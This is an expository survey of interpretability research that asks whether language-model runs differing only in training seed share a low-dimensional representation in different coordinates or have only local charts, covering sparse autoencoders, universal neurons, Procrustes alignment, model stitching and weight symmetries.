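# Shared-base and local-chart hypotheses for neural representations across training seeds

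## What is being compared when the same network is trained twice?

To train a neural network, a program sets its initial weights to random values and shuffles the training data, and an integer called the seed determines both. Changing only the seed produces a different set of final weights, although the two trained networks usually perform about equally well. Researchers have asked since at least 2015 whether two such networks also represent their inputs in the same way, and there are two competing hypotheses. Under the shared-base hypothesis, all runs learn the same low-dimensional structure, but each represents it in its own coordinates. Under the local-chart hypothesis, coordinates are valid only for one saved set of weights, or for one region of that network's inputs, and no single simple map relates the representations from different runs.

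Pythia-70m is a small public language model that works on tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, every layer produces a list of 512 numbers. Two training runs of the model reach about the same accuracy on standard tests, but when both are given the same sentence, their lists for the same token show almost no resemblance entry by entry. For example, entry 137 in one run has no evident relation to entry 137 in the other.

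In a toy case from *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), McCann, an independent researcher, trained a two-layer network of 104,448 parameters on strings of brackets, five times from independent random starts. At each position, the network had to report the type of bracket, the number of brackets still open and whether the string was valid so far. In three of four comparisons between runs, the output probabilities differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, zero when they are identical) of less than 0.0001, and the fourth was close to that threshold. But a tool fitted to the internal vectors of one run failed badly on those of the others. The similar outputs make it harder to argue that the tool failed because the runs had learned different functions.

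### Activation vectors and the tools that read them

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token, and a representation is the set of these vectors over many inputs. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the vector of most interest is the residual stream. It is a running total, because each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it.

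Each entry of the vector belongs to one unit, or neuron, so the units provide a natural set of axes. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many respond to several unrelated ones, which is one reason much of the field studies directions instead. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) describes the directional view, in which a property of the text, such as its sentiment or the truth of a statement, corresponds to a direction in activation space that may run across many units. Projecting the activation vector onto that direction gives the strength of the property. A space of 512 dimensions has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but room for many more that are nearly perpendicular, so a network could store more features than it has units, a hypothesis called superposition.

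A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such directions without labels. In the common form that McCann uses, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b.$$

The encoder $W_e$ turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ of feature strengths, and the ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. The decoder $W_d$ rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of its columns, which form the dictionary. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of $f$. The penalty drives most entries to zero, so each vector is rebuilt from only a few columns. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports more than 4,000 features from a layer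 of 512 neurons.

The usual score for the reconstruction is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, a constant guess of the mean scores 0, and anything below 0 is worse than that guess. When McCann applied one bracket network's SAE to the other networks, explained variance fell to between −1.53 and −0.58, which means a squared error roughly 1.6 to 2.5 times that of the constant guess. Across nine Pythia-70m runs the average fell as low as −2.11 at the worst layer. These numbers do not show that the runs hold different content. The encoder looks for features along directions fixed by the first run, and it would fail just as badly on a second run that stored the same features along other directions.

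A steering vector is added to a network's activations to change its output. To build one for sentiment, McCann fed 20 positive and 20 negative sentences to a Pythia-70m run, averaged the activations at layer 3 within each group and subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Adding a multiple of this difference to the residual stream should push the model's output toward positive sentiment. The steering vector, the SAE's dictionary and any claim about "neuron 137" all depend on the coordinates of one run. Applying any of them to another run requires a transition map, a function that converts the coordinates of one run into those of the other.

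### Four kinds of variation

Studies of "stability" and "universality" vary different things under similar names, and readers easily take evidence about one for evidence about another.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Bearing on the two hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the network | Architecture, dataset, training settings | Direct: compares run with run |
| Training step | The run itself | Direct: shows whether coordinates survive further training |
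| Seed of the SAE | The network and its activations | Indirect: measures the reliability of the instrument |
| Architecture or data | Varies from study to study | Indirect: adds causes of disagreement besides chance |

A network's seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) note that changing the seed in the Pythia runs also changes the training sequences themselves, not just their order, because the code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. Other designs vary less between runs. In one group of McCann's bracket networks, four runs inherited the trained input and output weights of a fifth and kept them frozen, which ties their coordinates together at the input and output. Agreement within that group is therefore weaker evidence for a shared structure than agreement between fully independent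 runs.

Training step matters because the local-chart hypothesis ties coordinates to a checkpoint, the saved weights at one step. Two checkpoints of one run share all their training up to the earlier one, but their coordinates can still differ greatly. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m run and found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fitted at one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on activations from the other, compared with 0.907 on activations from its own checkpoint.

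The SAE's seed is the easiest to overlook. Two SAEs trained on identical activations can learn different dictionaries, so different dictionaries don't necessarily mean that the networks differ. A study that trains one SAE per run and compares the dictionaries has changed both the network's seed and the SAE's, so it needs a control in which only the SAE's seed differs. Applying a single SAE to both runs avoids the problem.

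Comparisons across architectures or datasets can show that agreement is widespread, but they cannot establish whether chance or design caused any disagreement. Networks that differ only in seed may agree just modestly more than networks that differ in design, at least by one measure. de Varda and colleagues matched each unit of one model to its most correlated unit in another and checked the match on new sentences. Two Pythia-160M runs with different seeds had an average correlation of 0.30. The average over all twelve of their model pairs, eleven of which crossed model families or sizes, was 0.27.

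### From convergent learning to universal neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues posed the question in its modern form in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained image classifiers of the same design from four random initialisations, with accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They recorded each unit's activations over a whole validation set and correlated them with those of every unit in the same layer of another network. They then paired the units in two ways. The first matched each unit with its most correlated partner, allowing repeats, and the second used the one-to-one assignment that maximised the total correlation.

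In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Average agreement was lowest in the fourth layer. The one-to-one assignment left some units with almost unrelated partners, which Li and colleagues suggested could happen when two networks use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network uses six units to span the subspace of human faces and another uses five, the sixth unit has no counterpart even though both networks cover the same space. Overall, they found that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but differ in the particular units that span them, and that some features appear in one network and not in another. Supporters of either present-day hypothesis can cite part of this result.

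The evidence over the following years was mixed. Wang and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks with different initialisations showed very low similarity, but Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that a linear layer could stitch parts of different networks together with little loss in performance. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues speculated in the third claim of *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", where a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. This claim became known as the universality hypothesis.

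Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested it on single neurons, using five runs of GPT-2 that differed in their seed. They chose the same architecture and data on purpose, as the most favourable conditions, to get a rough upper bound on the agreement one should expect after larger changes. Over 100 million tokens they correlated every neuron $i$ of one run with every neuron $j$ of the four others. Since the best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by luck, they subtracted a baseline, the best correlation $\bar\rho$ obtainable after a random, approximately rotational mixing of the other run's neurons:

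$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big).$$

They counted a neuron as universal when this excess passed 0.5, but did not claim a principled reason for that threshold. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed. The share was 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. The neurons that passed fire rarely and strongly, and most have a clear interpretation. For example, one responds when the previous token contains a comma.

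Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at step 100,000 to 5.71% at step 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They also report that zeroing the universal neurons changed the model's predictions a great deal, while zeroing all the others, some 95% of the neurons, changed them very little. This would be very surprising if it held literally, and it needs to be independently replicated before anyone builds on it.

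A share of a few per cent is evidence against only one kind of universality. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish functional universality (the same outputs), algorithmic universality (the same computational steps), representational universality (the same information in the activations) and universality of implementation (the same job done by matching components). Counting matching neurons tests only the last of these. The shared-base hypothesis is that runs hold the same information in the same geometric arrangement, which is a form of representational agreement and could be true even if the runs had almost no neurons in common.

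### The public collections of repeated runs

Training a language model many times is expensive, so most published findings rest on a few public checkpoints. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) was an early remedy. It released 25 training runs of BERT-Base, a 12-layer model of width 768 that learns by filling in masked words. The runs differed in initial weights and data order, and each took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. For five of the runs, the release also included 28 intermediate checkpoints each. In the same year, Karamcheti and colleagues released ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes, 124 and 355 million parameters. Gurnee and colleagues took their five seeds at each size from that set.

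The largest collection by number of runs is PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues took five sizes of the Pythia language model (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) and added nine runs to the existing one at each size, for a total of fifty. Every run has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced in the first thousand steps and then a thousand steps apart up to step 143,000. At 160 million parameters, the release also includes three runs that change only the data order and three that change only the initial weights, so researchers can separate the effects of the two at that size.

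Two of the fifty Pythia runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, had sudden spikes in training loss and ended with abnormally low scores. A comparison that includes them will mix differences of coordinates with the effects of failed training. The other runs also behave less alike than one would expect from their accuracies. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the seeds' answers to individual multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. Some disagreement between the representations of two Pythia runs may therefore reflect real differences in what they compute, which a change of coordinates should not remove.

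The other limitation is scale. Madaan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ten times in 2024 but did not publish the checkpoints, so work on public collections is limited to models with at most a few hundred million parameters. McCann says his claims have yet to be tested by repeating the work at ten billion parameters or more.

### Specimen or kind

Sellam and colleagues distinguish an artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it: the architecture, data, initialisation scheme and loss function. An experiment on one checkpoint supports conclusions about the artifact, but researchers generally want conclusions about the procedure. For performance, they can average the score over many seeds and estimate the uncertainty by resampling both the seeds and the test examples. But averaging a coordinate, such as entry 137, over 25 runs is meaningless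 unless a map first brings the runs into a common frame, and under the local-chart hypothesis no simple map of this kind exists.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats the same difficulty as a problem of generalizing from a sample to a population, and points out that a finding may generalize in one respect and not in another. His test case was the previous-token head, an attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token (attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text). Across nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes, these heads appeared at nearly the same point in training, around step 1,000, but their location in the network varied considerably more. The claim that Pythia models develop a previous-token head early in training therefore describes Pythia models in general,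 whereas the claim that this head is head 1 of layer 3 describes one trained network.

The answer also affects where researchers should put their effort and which tools they should use. Gurnee and colleagues argue that if mechanisms recur across models, detailed study of one network can contribute to a kind of periodic table of circuits for use on the next. If mechanisms differ in every model, slow manual work on one checkpoint is less worthwhile, and automated methods that start afresh each time make more sense. De Varda and colleagues point out that if a network's axes are arbitrary, studying single neurons reveals nothing that studying random directions would not, whereas if the axes carry meaning, any comparison that ignores rotations will miss part of what two networks share.

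## What exactly does each hypothesis claim, and what would tell them apart?

"Shared base" and "local chart" are descriptive labels, and the papers that defend either position use other terms. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) argues that independently trained networks express similar structure in incompatible coordinate systems, rather than having fundamentally different representations. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models trained on the same data all draw on one universal set of features. *A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) rejects the assumption that a single dictionary of features can describe a layer in every context, and uses many local dictionaries instead. These positions don't directly contradict each other, because Bello and colleagues compare models of different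 sizes, whereas Javidnia compares regions inside one trained model. Applying either position to training seeds requires stating it more exactly.

### The shared base as an equation

Let $h_s(x)$ be the activation vector, of width $d$, that run $s$ produces at some layer for input $x$, after subtracting the run's average vector. The shared-base hypothesis states that

$$h_s(x) = A_s\, z(x) + e_s(x), \qquad z(x) \in \mathbb{R}^k, \quad k \ll d.$$

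The base is the vector $z(x)$, which has $k$ entries and depends only on the input, so it is the same for every run. The matrix $A_s$ depends only on the run and gives each of the $k$ coordinates a direction in that run's activation space. The residual $e_s(x)$ depends on both the input and the run, and the hypothesis requires it to be small. If Pythia-70m had a shared base with $k = 50$, the same 50 numbers per token would account for nearly all of the layer's 512-dimensional activation in each of the ten public runs.

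The condition on $k$ is necessary because without it the equation can always be satisfied. One could stack the activation vectors of all the runs into one long vector $z$ and let $A_s$ select the block for run $s$, which would make the residual zero whatever the runs had learned. The columns of $A_s$ must also be linearly independent, so that all $k$ coordinates of $z$ can be recovered from any single run.

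Bello and colleagues instead assume a universal space with more dimensions than either model, and treat each model's activations as a projection of it. They derive an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) from one model to the other by inverting the first model's projection and then applying the second's. But a projection to fewer dimensions discards information that inverting it can't restore. The derivation is therefore exact only if the first model's activations preserve all the information that the second's contain. A low-dimensional base meets this condition because both models have enough dimensions to represent all of it.

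The hypothesis is about a training procedure, so the equation should also hold for runs not yet trained. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a suitable definition, under which agreement is reliable at level $1-\delta$ if two networks trained with independent randomness meet a given criterion of agreement with probability at least $1-\delta$. One well-matched pair of seeds is therefore weak evidence of reliable agreement.

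### Charts, atlases and transition maps

In geometry, a chart assigns coordinates to part of a space. It consists of a region $U$ and a continuous, invertible map $\varphi$ from $U$ to lists of $k$ numbers. An atlas is a set of charts whose regions together cover the whole space. Where two charts $a$ and $b$ overlap, each point has two sets of coordinates, and the transition map $\varphi_b \circ \varphi_a^{-1}$ converts $a$'s coordinates into $b$'s. For example, no single chart can cover the Earth's surface, but two can if one leaves out only the North Pole and the other only the South Pole.

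Local charts can appear even when all runs share one underlying space. Suppose that every run encodes the same $z$ through a nonlinear function, $h_s(x) = f_s(z(x))$, instead of a matrix. Then no single matrix converts one run's activations into another's, but a different matrix works approximately in each small region, so a researcher who fits matrices will find local charts. The two hypotheses differ only on how simple the transition maps between runs are, how much of the input space one map covers, and how much of the activations it accounts for.

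Let $\mathcal{G}$ be a class of simple maps, such as rotations. For runs $s$ and $t$ and a region $U$ of inputs, let $T^U_{s\to t}$ be the map in $\mathcal{G}$ that best predicts $h_t$ from $h_s$ on $U$. Under the local-chart hypothesis, no single map in $\mathcal{G}$ has a small error over all inputs. In the weaker version, each regional map $T^U_{s\to t}$ has a small error on its own region, but the maps differ from region to region. In the stronger version, the regional maps have large errors too, and a set of coordinates is valid for only one checkpoint.

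Javidnia shows how to test for an atlas in practice, though within a single network. He grouped the token activations of Meta's language model Llama 3.2 3B Instruct into clusters, described each cluster by its own principal directions, and fitted an orthogonal map between neighbouring clusters. He then multiplied the maps around closed loops of clusters. He proves that if the product around a loop differs from the identity, no choice of local coordinates can make all the maps on that loop the identity at once. *Semantic Sections* (2026) follows candidate features from one context to the next in a similar way. In Google's Gemma, it identifies fourteen features that stay consistent around loops, four that come back altered, and eight that are consistent only along paths without loops.

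Evidence against a shared base has to come from comparing runs, however, because path dependence can arise inside a single network. All of Javidnia's clusters lie in one activation space with one set of axes. Their local directions can still turn from place to place if the surface they lie on is curved, just as an arrow carried around a large triangle on a globe, always kept as straight as possible, comes back pointing another way. Two runs could contain the same curved surface, one a rotated copy of the other, and both would show path dependence while sharing a base.

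### The ladder of permitted maps

Whether two runs "share" a representation depends on which differences count as a mere change of coordinates. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the usual choices and arranges them in a hierarchy. The list below gives the main ones, from strictest to most permissive, and adds the unrestricted smooth map. The counts are for a layer of width 512.

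| Permitted map | Adjustable numbers | What it always preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | Everything |
| Permutation of the units | None, but 512! orderings | Each unit's activations, under a new label |
| Rotation (including reflections) | 130,816 | Distances and angles between inputs |
| Any invertible linear map | 262,144 | What a linear classifier can read from the layer |
| Any smooth invertible map | No limit | Whether two inputs have distinct vectors |

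Each row includes the rows above it, so two runs that match under a permutation also match under a rotation, but not necessarily the other way round. Shi and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement over whether networks converge arises because studies apply criteria of different strength to the same models.

Researchers disagree about where to stop. Raghu and colleagues favoured ignoring all invertible linear maps, since the next linear layer could undo any of them without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues replied that the course of training does depend on such maps, and that rotations capture the practical differences better. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, add a mathematical reason. If the permitted maps form a group (so that one can compose and invert them) and preserve distances, then the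 smallest remaining error after alignment,

$$d(X_1, X_2) = \min_{T \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert X_1 - X_2 T \rVert,$$

is a true distance. (Here $X_s$ is a matrix with one row per input.) It is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. Ordinary regression lacks this symmetry, because predicting run 2 from run 1 generally gives a different score from predicting run 1 from run 2.

Rotations also discard any meaning in the native axes, as de Varda and colleagues pointed out. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word vectors with an axis from "dark" to "bright".

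Each hypothesis has to specify which maps between runs it allows, because both ends of the ladder give trivial answers. Under the identity map, almost no two runs share anything. McCann's SAEs, applied unchanged to another run, did worse than predicting the mean. At the permissive end, almost everything is shared. A linear map has 512 adjustable parameters for each coordinate it predicts, so it can exactly fit 512 tokens with linearly independent activation vectors, whatever the other run has learned. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can align any algorithm perfectly with any neural network. Its experiments achieved near-perfect alignment even with untrained, randomly initialised networks.

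Testing the map on new inputs guards well against the linear version of this problem, because a map that fits only its 512 training tokens will fail on new ones. It is not enough for the nonlinear version, because the alignments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also worked on unseen test data. Anyone claiming that runs share a base should therefore name the class of maps in advance and report how well the same class does on networks that have learned nothing in common, such as untrained ones.

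### Estimating a common space from several runs

Separate plots of individual runs cannot tell the two hypotheses apart. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) plots the layer-5 representations of many runs that differ only in their seed, at ten checkpoints each. The runs' plots look markedly different early in training and stay different. But each plot uses axes fitted to that checkpoint alone, so two plots can differ because of the axes, the representations or both. To tell which, researchers need to put all the runs on the same axes.

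The standard method is generalised Procrustes analysis, which Achara, Gaintseva and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Way Representation Alignment*, adapt to neural networks. It looks for one rotation $\Omega_s$ per run and one common matrix $U$ that minimise

$$\sum_{s} \lVert X_s \Omega_s - U \rVert^2 .$$

The procedure alternates between setting $U$ to the average of the rotated representations, which is the best choice for fixed rotations, and finding the best rotation for each run with $U$ fixed. Each rotation can be computed exactly from the singular value decomposition (a standard factorisation) of $X_s^\top U$. Repeating these steps lowers the total error until it levels off, possibly at a local minimum. This gives each run a map into the common space, and combining one run's map with the inverse of another's gives the map between those two runs.

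Neuroscientists faced the same problem earlier because two people who watch the same film have similar patterns of brain activity that are laid out differently across the cortex. Their solution, hyperalignment, rotates each person's responses into a common space. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes the steps for people who watched a nature documentary. One arbitrarily chosen person serves as the reference. The algorithm rotates a second person's responses to match the reference, averages the two, rotates a third person's responses to match that average, and so on. It then aligns everyone's responses to the resulting template and averages them again.

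*Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) also describes a version for the whole cortex. It fits a separate rotation in each of many small, overlapping patches and combines them into one large matrix, which is close to a rotation within each patch but not over the whole brain. The method shows that a common space and local maps can coexist. But the patches group neighbouring places in the brain rather than similar stimuli, so it doesn't test whether the map changes with the input.

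The shared response model, introduced by Chen, Chen and colleagues in *A Reduced-Dimension fMRI Shared Response Model*, requires the common space to be small, unlike generalised Procrustes and the basic form of hyperalignment. It has the same form as the shared-base equation, with people in place of runs. Each person's data equal a personal matrix times a shared response of $k$ dimensions, plus an error. The columns of each personal matrix are perpendicular and of unit length.

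Chen and colleagues found that it matters where one measures the error. Written in the notation used here, the two options are

$$\sum_s \lVert h_s - A_s z \rVert^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_s \lVert A_s^\top h_s - z \rVert^2 ,$$

each summed over inputs. The left-hand version asks whether the base can reproduce the original activations. The right-hand version asks only whether the runs agree once projected into the small space, and it has a degenerate solution: choose directions along which the activations hardly vary, and all the projections agree because all are close to zero. When Chen and colleagues minimised the right-hand error on brain data, accuracy on a separate image-classification test got worse as the error fell. High agreement inside a fitted common space is therefore not enough, unless the space also accounts for the activations it came from.

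The axes of the estimated space have no individual meaning. If $z$ and $A_s$ solve the equation, so do $Qz$ and $A_s Q^\top$ for any $k \times k$ rotation $Q$. Two laboratories that fit a base to separate sets of runs must therefore align their bases before comparing them.

### Predicting a held-out run

The shared-base equation predicts that a $z$ estimated from some runs will also account for the activations of a new run. To test this with ten runs of Pythia-70m, for example, we could estimate $z$ from nine, hold it fixed, and fit only the tenth run's matrix $A_{10}$ on one set of texts. We would then compute $z$ from the nine runs for a second set of texts and check whether $A_{10}z$ predicts the tenth run's activations. Chen and colleagues tested their model in a similar way. They left one person out while estimating the shared response, and then tried to locate 18-second segments of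 that person's remaining data in the film.

The two hypotheses predict different curves of explained variance as $k$ grows. The ceiling for each $k$ is the variance that the tenth run's own best $k$ directions explain on the same texts. If the shared-base hypothesis is right, the variance explained by the prediction stays close to this ceiling, and both curves level off at a $k$ far below 512. Under the local-chart hypothesis, the prediction's curve levels off well below the ceiling. Results could also fall in between, in which case the gap measures how much of the run's structure is private to it.

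A matching score can look much better than explained variance, because picking the right image out of thousands requires far less agreement between models than predicting its vector. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the representations of a range of image classifiers into one common space, then checked whether an image's vector in one model lay closest to the same image's vector in another. With ResNet-50, this held for 87% of 5,000 new images, compared with 0.02% expected from guessing. But the average dimension-by-dimension correlation between ResNet-50 and the other models was 0.53, which accounts for about 28% of the variance.

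Correlation in the shared coordinates can mislead too. In Chen and colleagues' data, this correlation was higher with 50 shared dimensions than with all 813, because a small space keeps only what people have most in common. Explained variance in the original activations also accounts for the variation that the small space leaves out.

### Going round a loop

If all runs share a base, the maps between them must be consistent. Let $A_s^{+}$ be the matrix that recovers $z$ from $A_s z$. The map from run $s$ to run $t$ is then $T_{s\to t} = A_t A_s^{+}$, and

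$$T_{2\to3}\,T_{1\to2} = A_3 A_2^{+} A_2 A_1^{+} = A_3 A_1^{+} = T_{1\to3}.$$

Going from run 1 to run 3 through run 2 should give the same result as going directly. With ten runs, there are 120 groups of three to check.

The check can fail, for example, when each run represents two of three unrelated quantities $a$, $b$ and $c$ with equal variance. Run 1 represents $a$ and $b$, run 2 represents $b$ and $c$, and run 3 represents $c$ and $a$. Every pair of runs shares one quantity, so the best linear map between any two explains half the variance. But the map from run 1 to run 2 carries only $b$, and the map from run 2 to run 3 carries only $c$, so applying one after the other explains 0%. The direct map from run 1 to run 3 carries $a$ and explains 50%. A study that compared only pairs of runs would report moderate sharing throughout, although no quantity is common to all three.

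When the maps are rotations, the triangle inequality implies that the error of the two-step route is at most the sum of the errors of its steps. The loop test is therefore of little use when the pairwise maps are nearly perfect, and most useful when each leaves a sizeable residual.

The maps must also be fitted pair by pair. Achara and colleagues note that maps passing through a common space are consistent by construction, so their consistency is not evidence for either hypothesis. The two kinds of map can still be compared on accuracy, as *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) does for five models of different design. In the middle half of the networks, separate maps for each pair retrieved the matching input with an accuracy of 0.56 to 0.67, compared with 0.26 to 0.40 for maps through the common space and 0.031 for chance. The common space was worth using only at the final layer.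 We would expect this pattern if pairs of models share structure in the middle layers that the whole group doesn't, but differences in design may be responsible, and the experiment would have to be repeated with models that differ only in seed.

The common-base hypothesis also predicts that additional runs should help, because each one improves the estimate of $z$. Translating through the common space could therefore work better than a direct map fitted to two runs alone. Achara and colleagues saw this with two image models deliberately trained on different views of the data, in a version of the CIFAR-100 image set where simple edge drawings replaced 85% of the pictures. The direct rotation between the two models worked poorly, but translation between them improved steadily as the researchers added ordinary models to the common space.

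### One map or several

The weaker local-chart hypothesis allows each region of inputs to have its own map, and a global score can easily miss these local maps. Suppose two runs represent six inputs in two dimensions, as follows.

| Input | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| 5 | (11, 0) | (10, 1) |
| 6 | (10, 1) | (9, 0) |

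Inputs 1 to 3 have the same coordinates in both runs. Inputs 4 to 6 form the same triangle in both, but in run 2 it is rotated by 90 degrees about the point (10, 0).

The identity map predicts that run 2 equals run 1. This is wrong only for inputs 5 and 6, with a squared error of 2 each, or 4 in total. The squared distances of run 2's points from their mean add up to 133.3. Explained variance is therefore $1 - 4/133.3 = 0.97$, which looks like excellent agreement.

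The identity map fits much worse within the second group. Subtracting the group's mean in each run leaves only the arrangement of its three points. Run 2's points then have a total squared distance of $4/3$ from their mean, and the identity map makes a squared error of $8/3$. Explained variance is $1 - 2 = -1$, because the map's squared error is twice that of predicting the group's mean for every point.

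The global score is high because most of the variance comes from the distance of about 10 between the groups, which both runs represent alike. Even the best global maps fit the second group badly. The best single rotation turns the plane by about half a degree and scores 0.975 overall, but about −0.98 in the second group. The best affine map scores 0.987 overall, but about −0.01 in the second group. A separate map for each group fits perfectly. In a language model, the two groups might be program code and ordinary prose. A researcher could then report 97% agreement between runs that arrange the content of one kind of text quite differently.

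To run this test on real networks, researchers should divide the inputs into regions, fit one global map and a separate map for each region, and compare the two on new inputs after centring within each region. The comparison needs new inputs because the regional maps always do at least as well on the data used for fitting. Ten regional rotations at width 512 have about 1.3 million parameters, while a global one has 130,816. If the regional maps are also clearly better on new inputs, there are local charts that the global map obscured. If neither kind of map does well within a region, the evidence favours the stronger version of the hypothesis, in which no simple map relates the runs at all.

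The regions can be as small as a single input. After rotating their models into the common space, Saha and colleagues scored each image by how closely the models' vectors for it agreed. Clear, typical images scored high and cluttered or ambiguous ones scored low, and mostly the same images scored low whichever group of trained models the researchers used. So the size of the residual depends on the input, at least across different model designs. But a large residual on a difficult image could mean either that the models have different coordinates there or that they interpret the image differently.

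### Removing the residual

A direction with little variance may decide a network's output, and one with a lot of variance may have no effect on it, so explained variance alone can't show whether the shared part contains everything the network uses. To test this, a researcher can replace a run's activations $h_s(x)$ with the shared part $A_s z(x)$, compute the remaining layers, and measure how much the output changes. In the reverse experiment, the researcher keeps only the residual. If the base holds what the network uses, the output should stay nearly the same in the first experiment and degrade severely in the second. If removing a small residual ruins the output, the runs depend on private structure that accounts for little of the variance.

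A related experiment, model stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a fitted map. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the map to be flexible enough to allow a non-trivial change of coordinates without adding computing power that the two halves lack. Even a modest map can be misleading if it is trained to produce correct outputs. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) got high accuracy when they connected a late layer of one small image network to a much earlier layer of another, although the two layers should represent quite different things. They suspect that the map produced some other set of activations that happened to give the right answers. It is safer to fit the map to the activations alone and look at the outputs only afterwards.

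The Pythia seeds give different answers to many test questions, so removing the residual should change some outputs even if the shared-base hypothesis is largely right. The hypothesis predicts that the changes will mostly be on those questions. If removing the residual also causes errors on questions that all the seeds answer correctly, then each run depends on its private structure even for abilities that all the runs share.

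## Why should coordinates differ between runs, and what does theory say must agree?

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function and so give the same training loss. Two runs can therefore learn the same function but represent it in different coordinates. Several theorems limit how much the coordinates can differ, but each depends on conditions that trained networks only partly meet.

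### Weight changes that leave every output alone

McCann lists these changes for his bracket network. The simplest is to reorder the hidden neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately. His MLP computes $W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$, so reordering the rows of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the columns of $W_{\text{out}}$ in the same way only changes the order in which the terms are added. With 256 neurons per layer, there are 256! such orderings. Each neuron can also have its own scale, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ for any positive $c$. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ changes its activation but not the MLP's output.

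Attention heads have a continuous freedom as well. A head maps each token's vector into a small inner space, of 16 dimensions in the bracket network, where it computes a query $q$ for one token and a key $k$ for another. How strongly one token attends to the other depends on the dot product $q \cdot k$. For any rotation $R$, $(Rq)\cdot(Rk) = q \cdot k$, so rotating the query and key matrices together has no effect on attention. The matrices that carry the content from token to token allow a separate rotation of the same kind. (Pythia applies position-dependent rotations to part of each query and key, which restricts the joint rotation of queries and keys but not the rotation of the content.)

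Rotating the residual stream matters most for comparing runs. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$ on the right. The activation vector $h$ becomes $Qh$. For the output matrix $U$, which turns the final vector into a score for each token,

$$(UQ^\top)(Qh) = U(Q^\top Q)h = Uh.$$

For example, let $h = (3, 4)$ and let a token's output row be $(1, 2)$, so the score is 11. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives $(-4, 3)$ and $(-2, 1)$, and the score is still $8 + 3 = 11$. The rotations cancel in the same way wherever a layer reads the stream. Each layer then adds a rotated version of its original output, so the stream stays rotated from the first layer to the last.

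Normalisation can prevent the cancellation. McCann's network uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't affect the division, because it preserves the vector's length, but it mixes entries whose gains may differ. Researchers can fix this by folding the gains into the next weight matrix, $W$. If $n$ is the normalised vector before the gains are applied and $g$ is the list of gains, then $W(\mathrm{diag}(g)\,n) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(g))\,n$. After folding, all gains equal 1 and the rotation again changes no output. GPT-2 and Pythia use a normalisation that also subtracts the average entry, but this step is linear, so researchers can fold it into neighbouring weights too.

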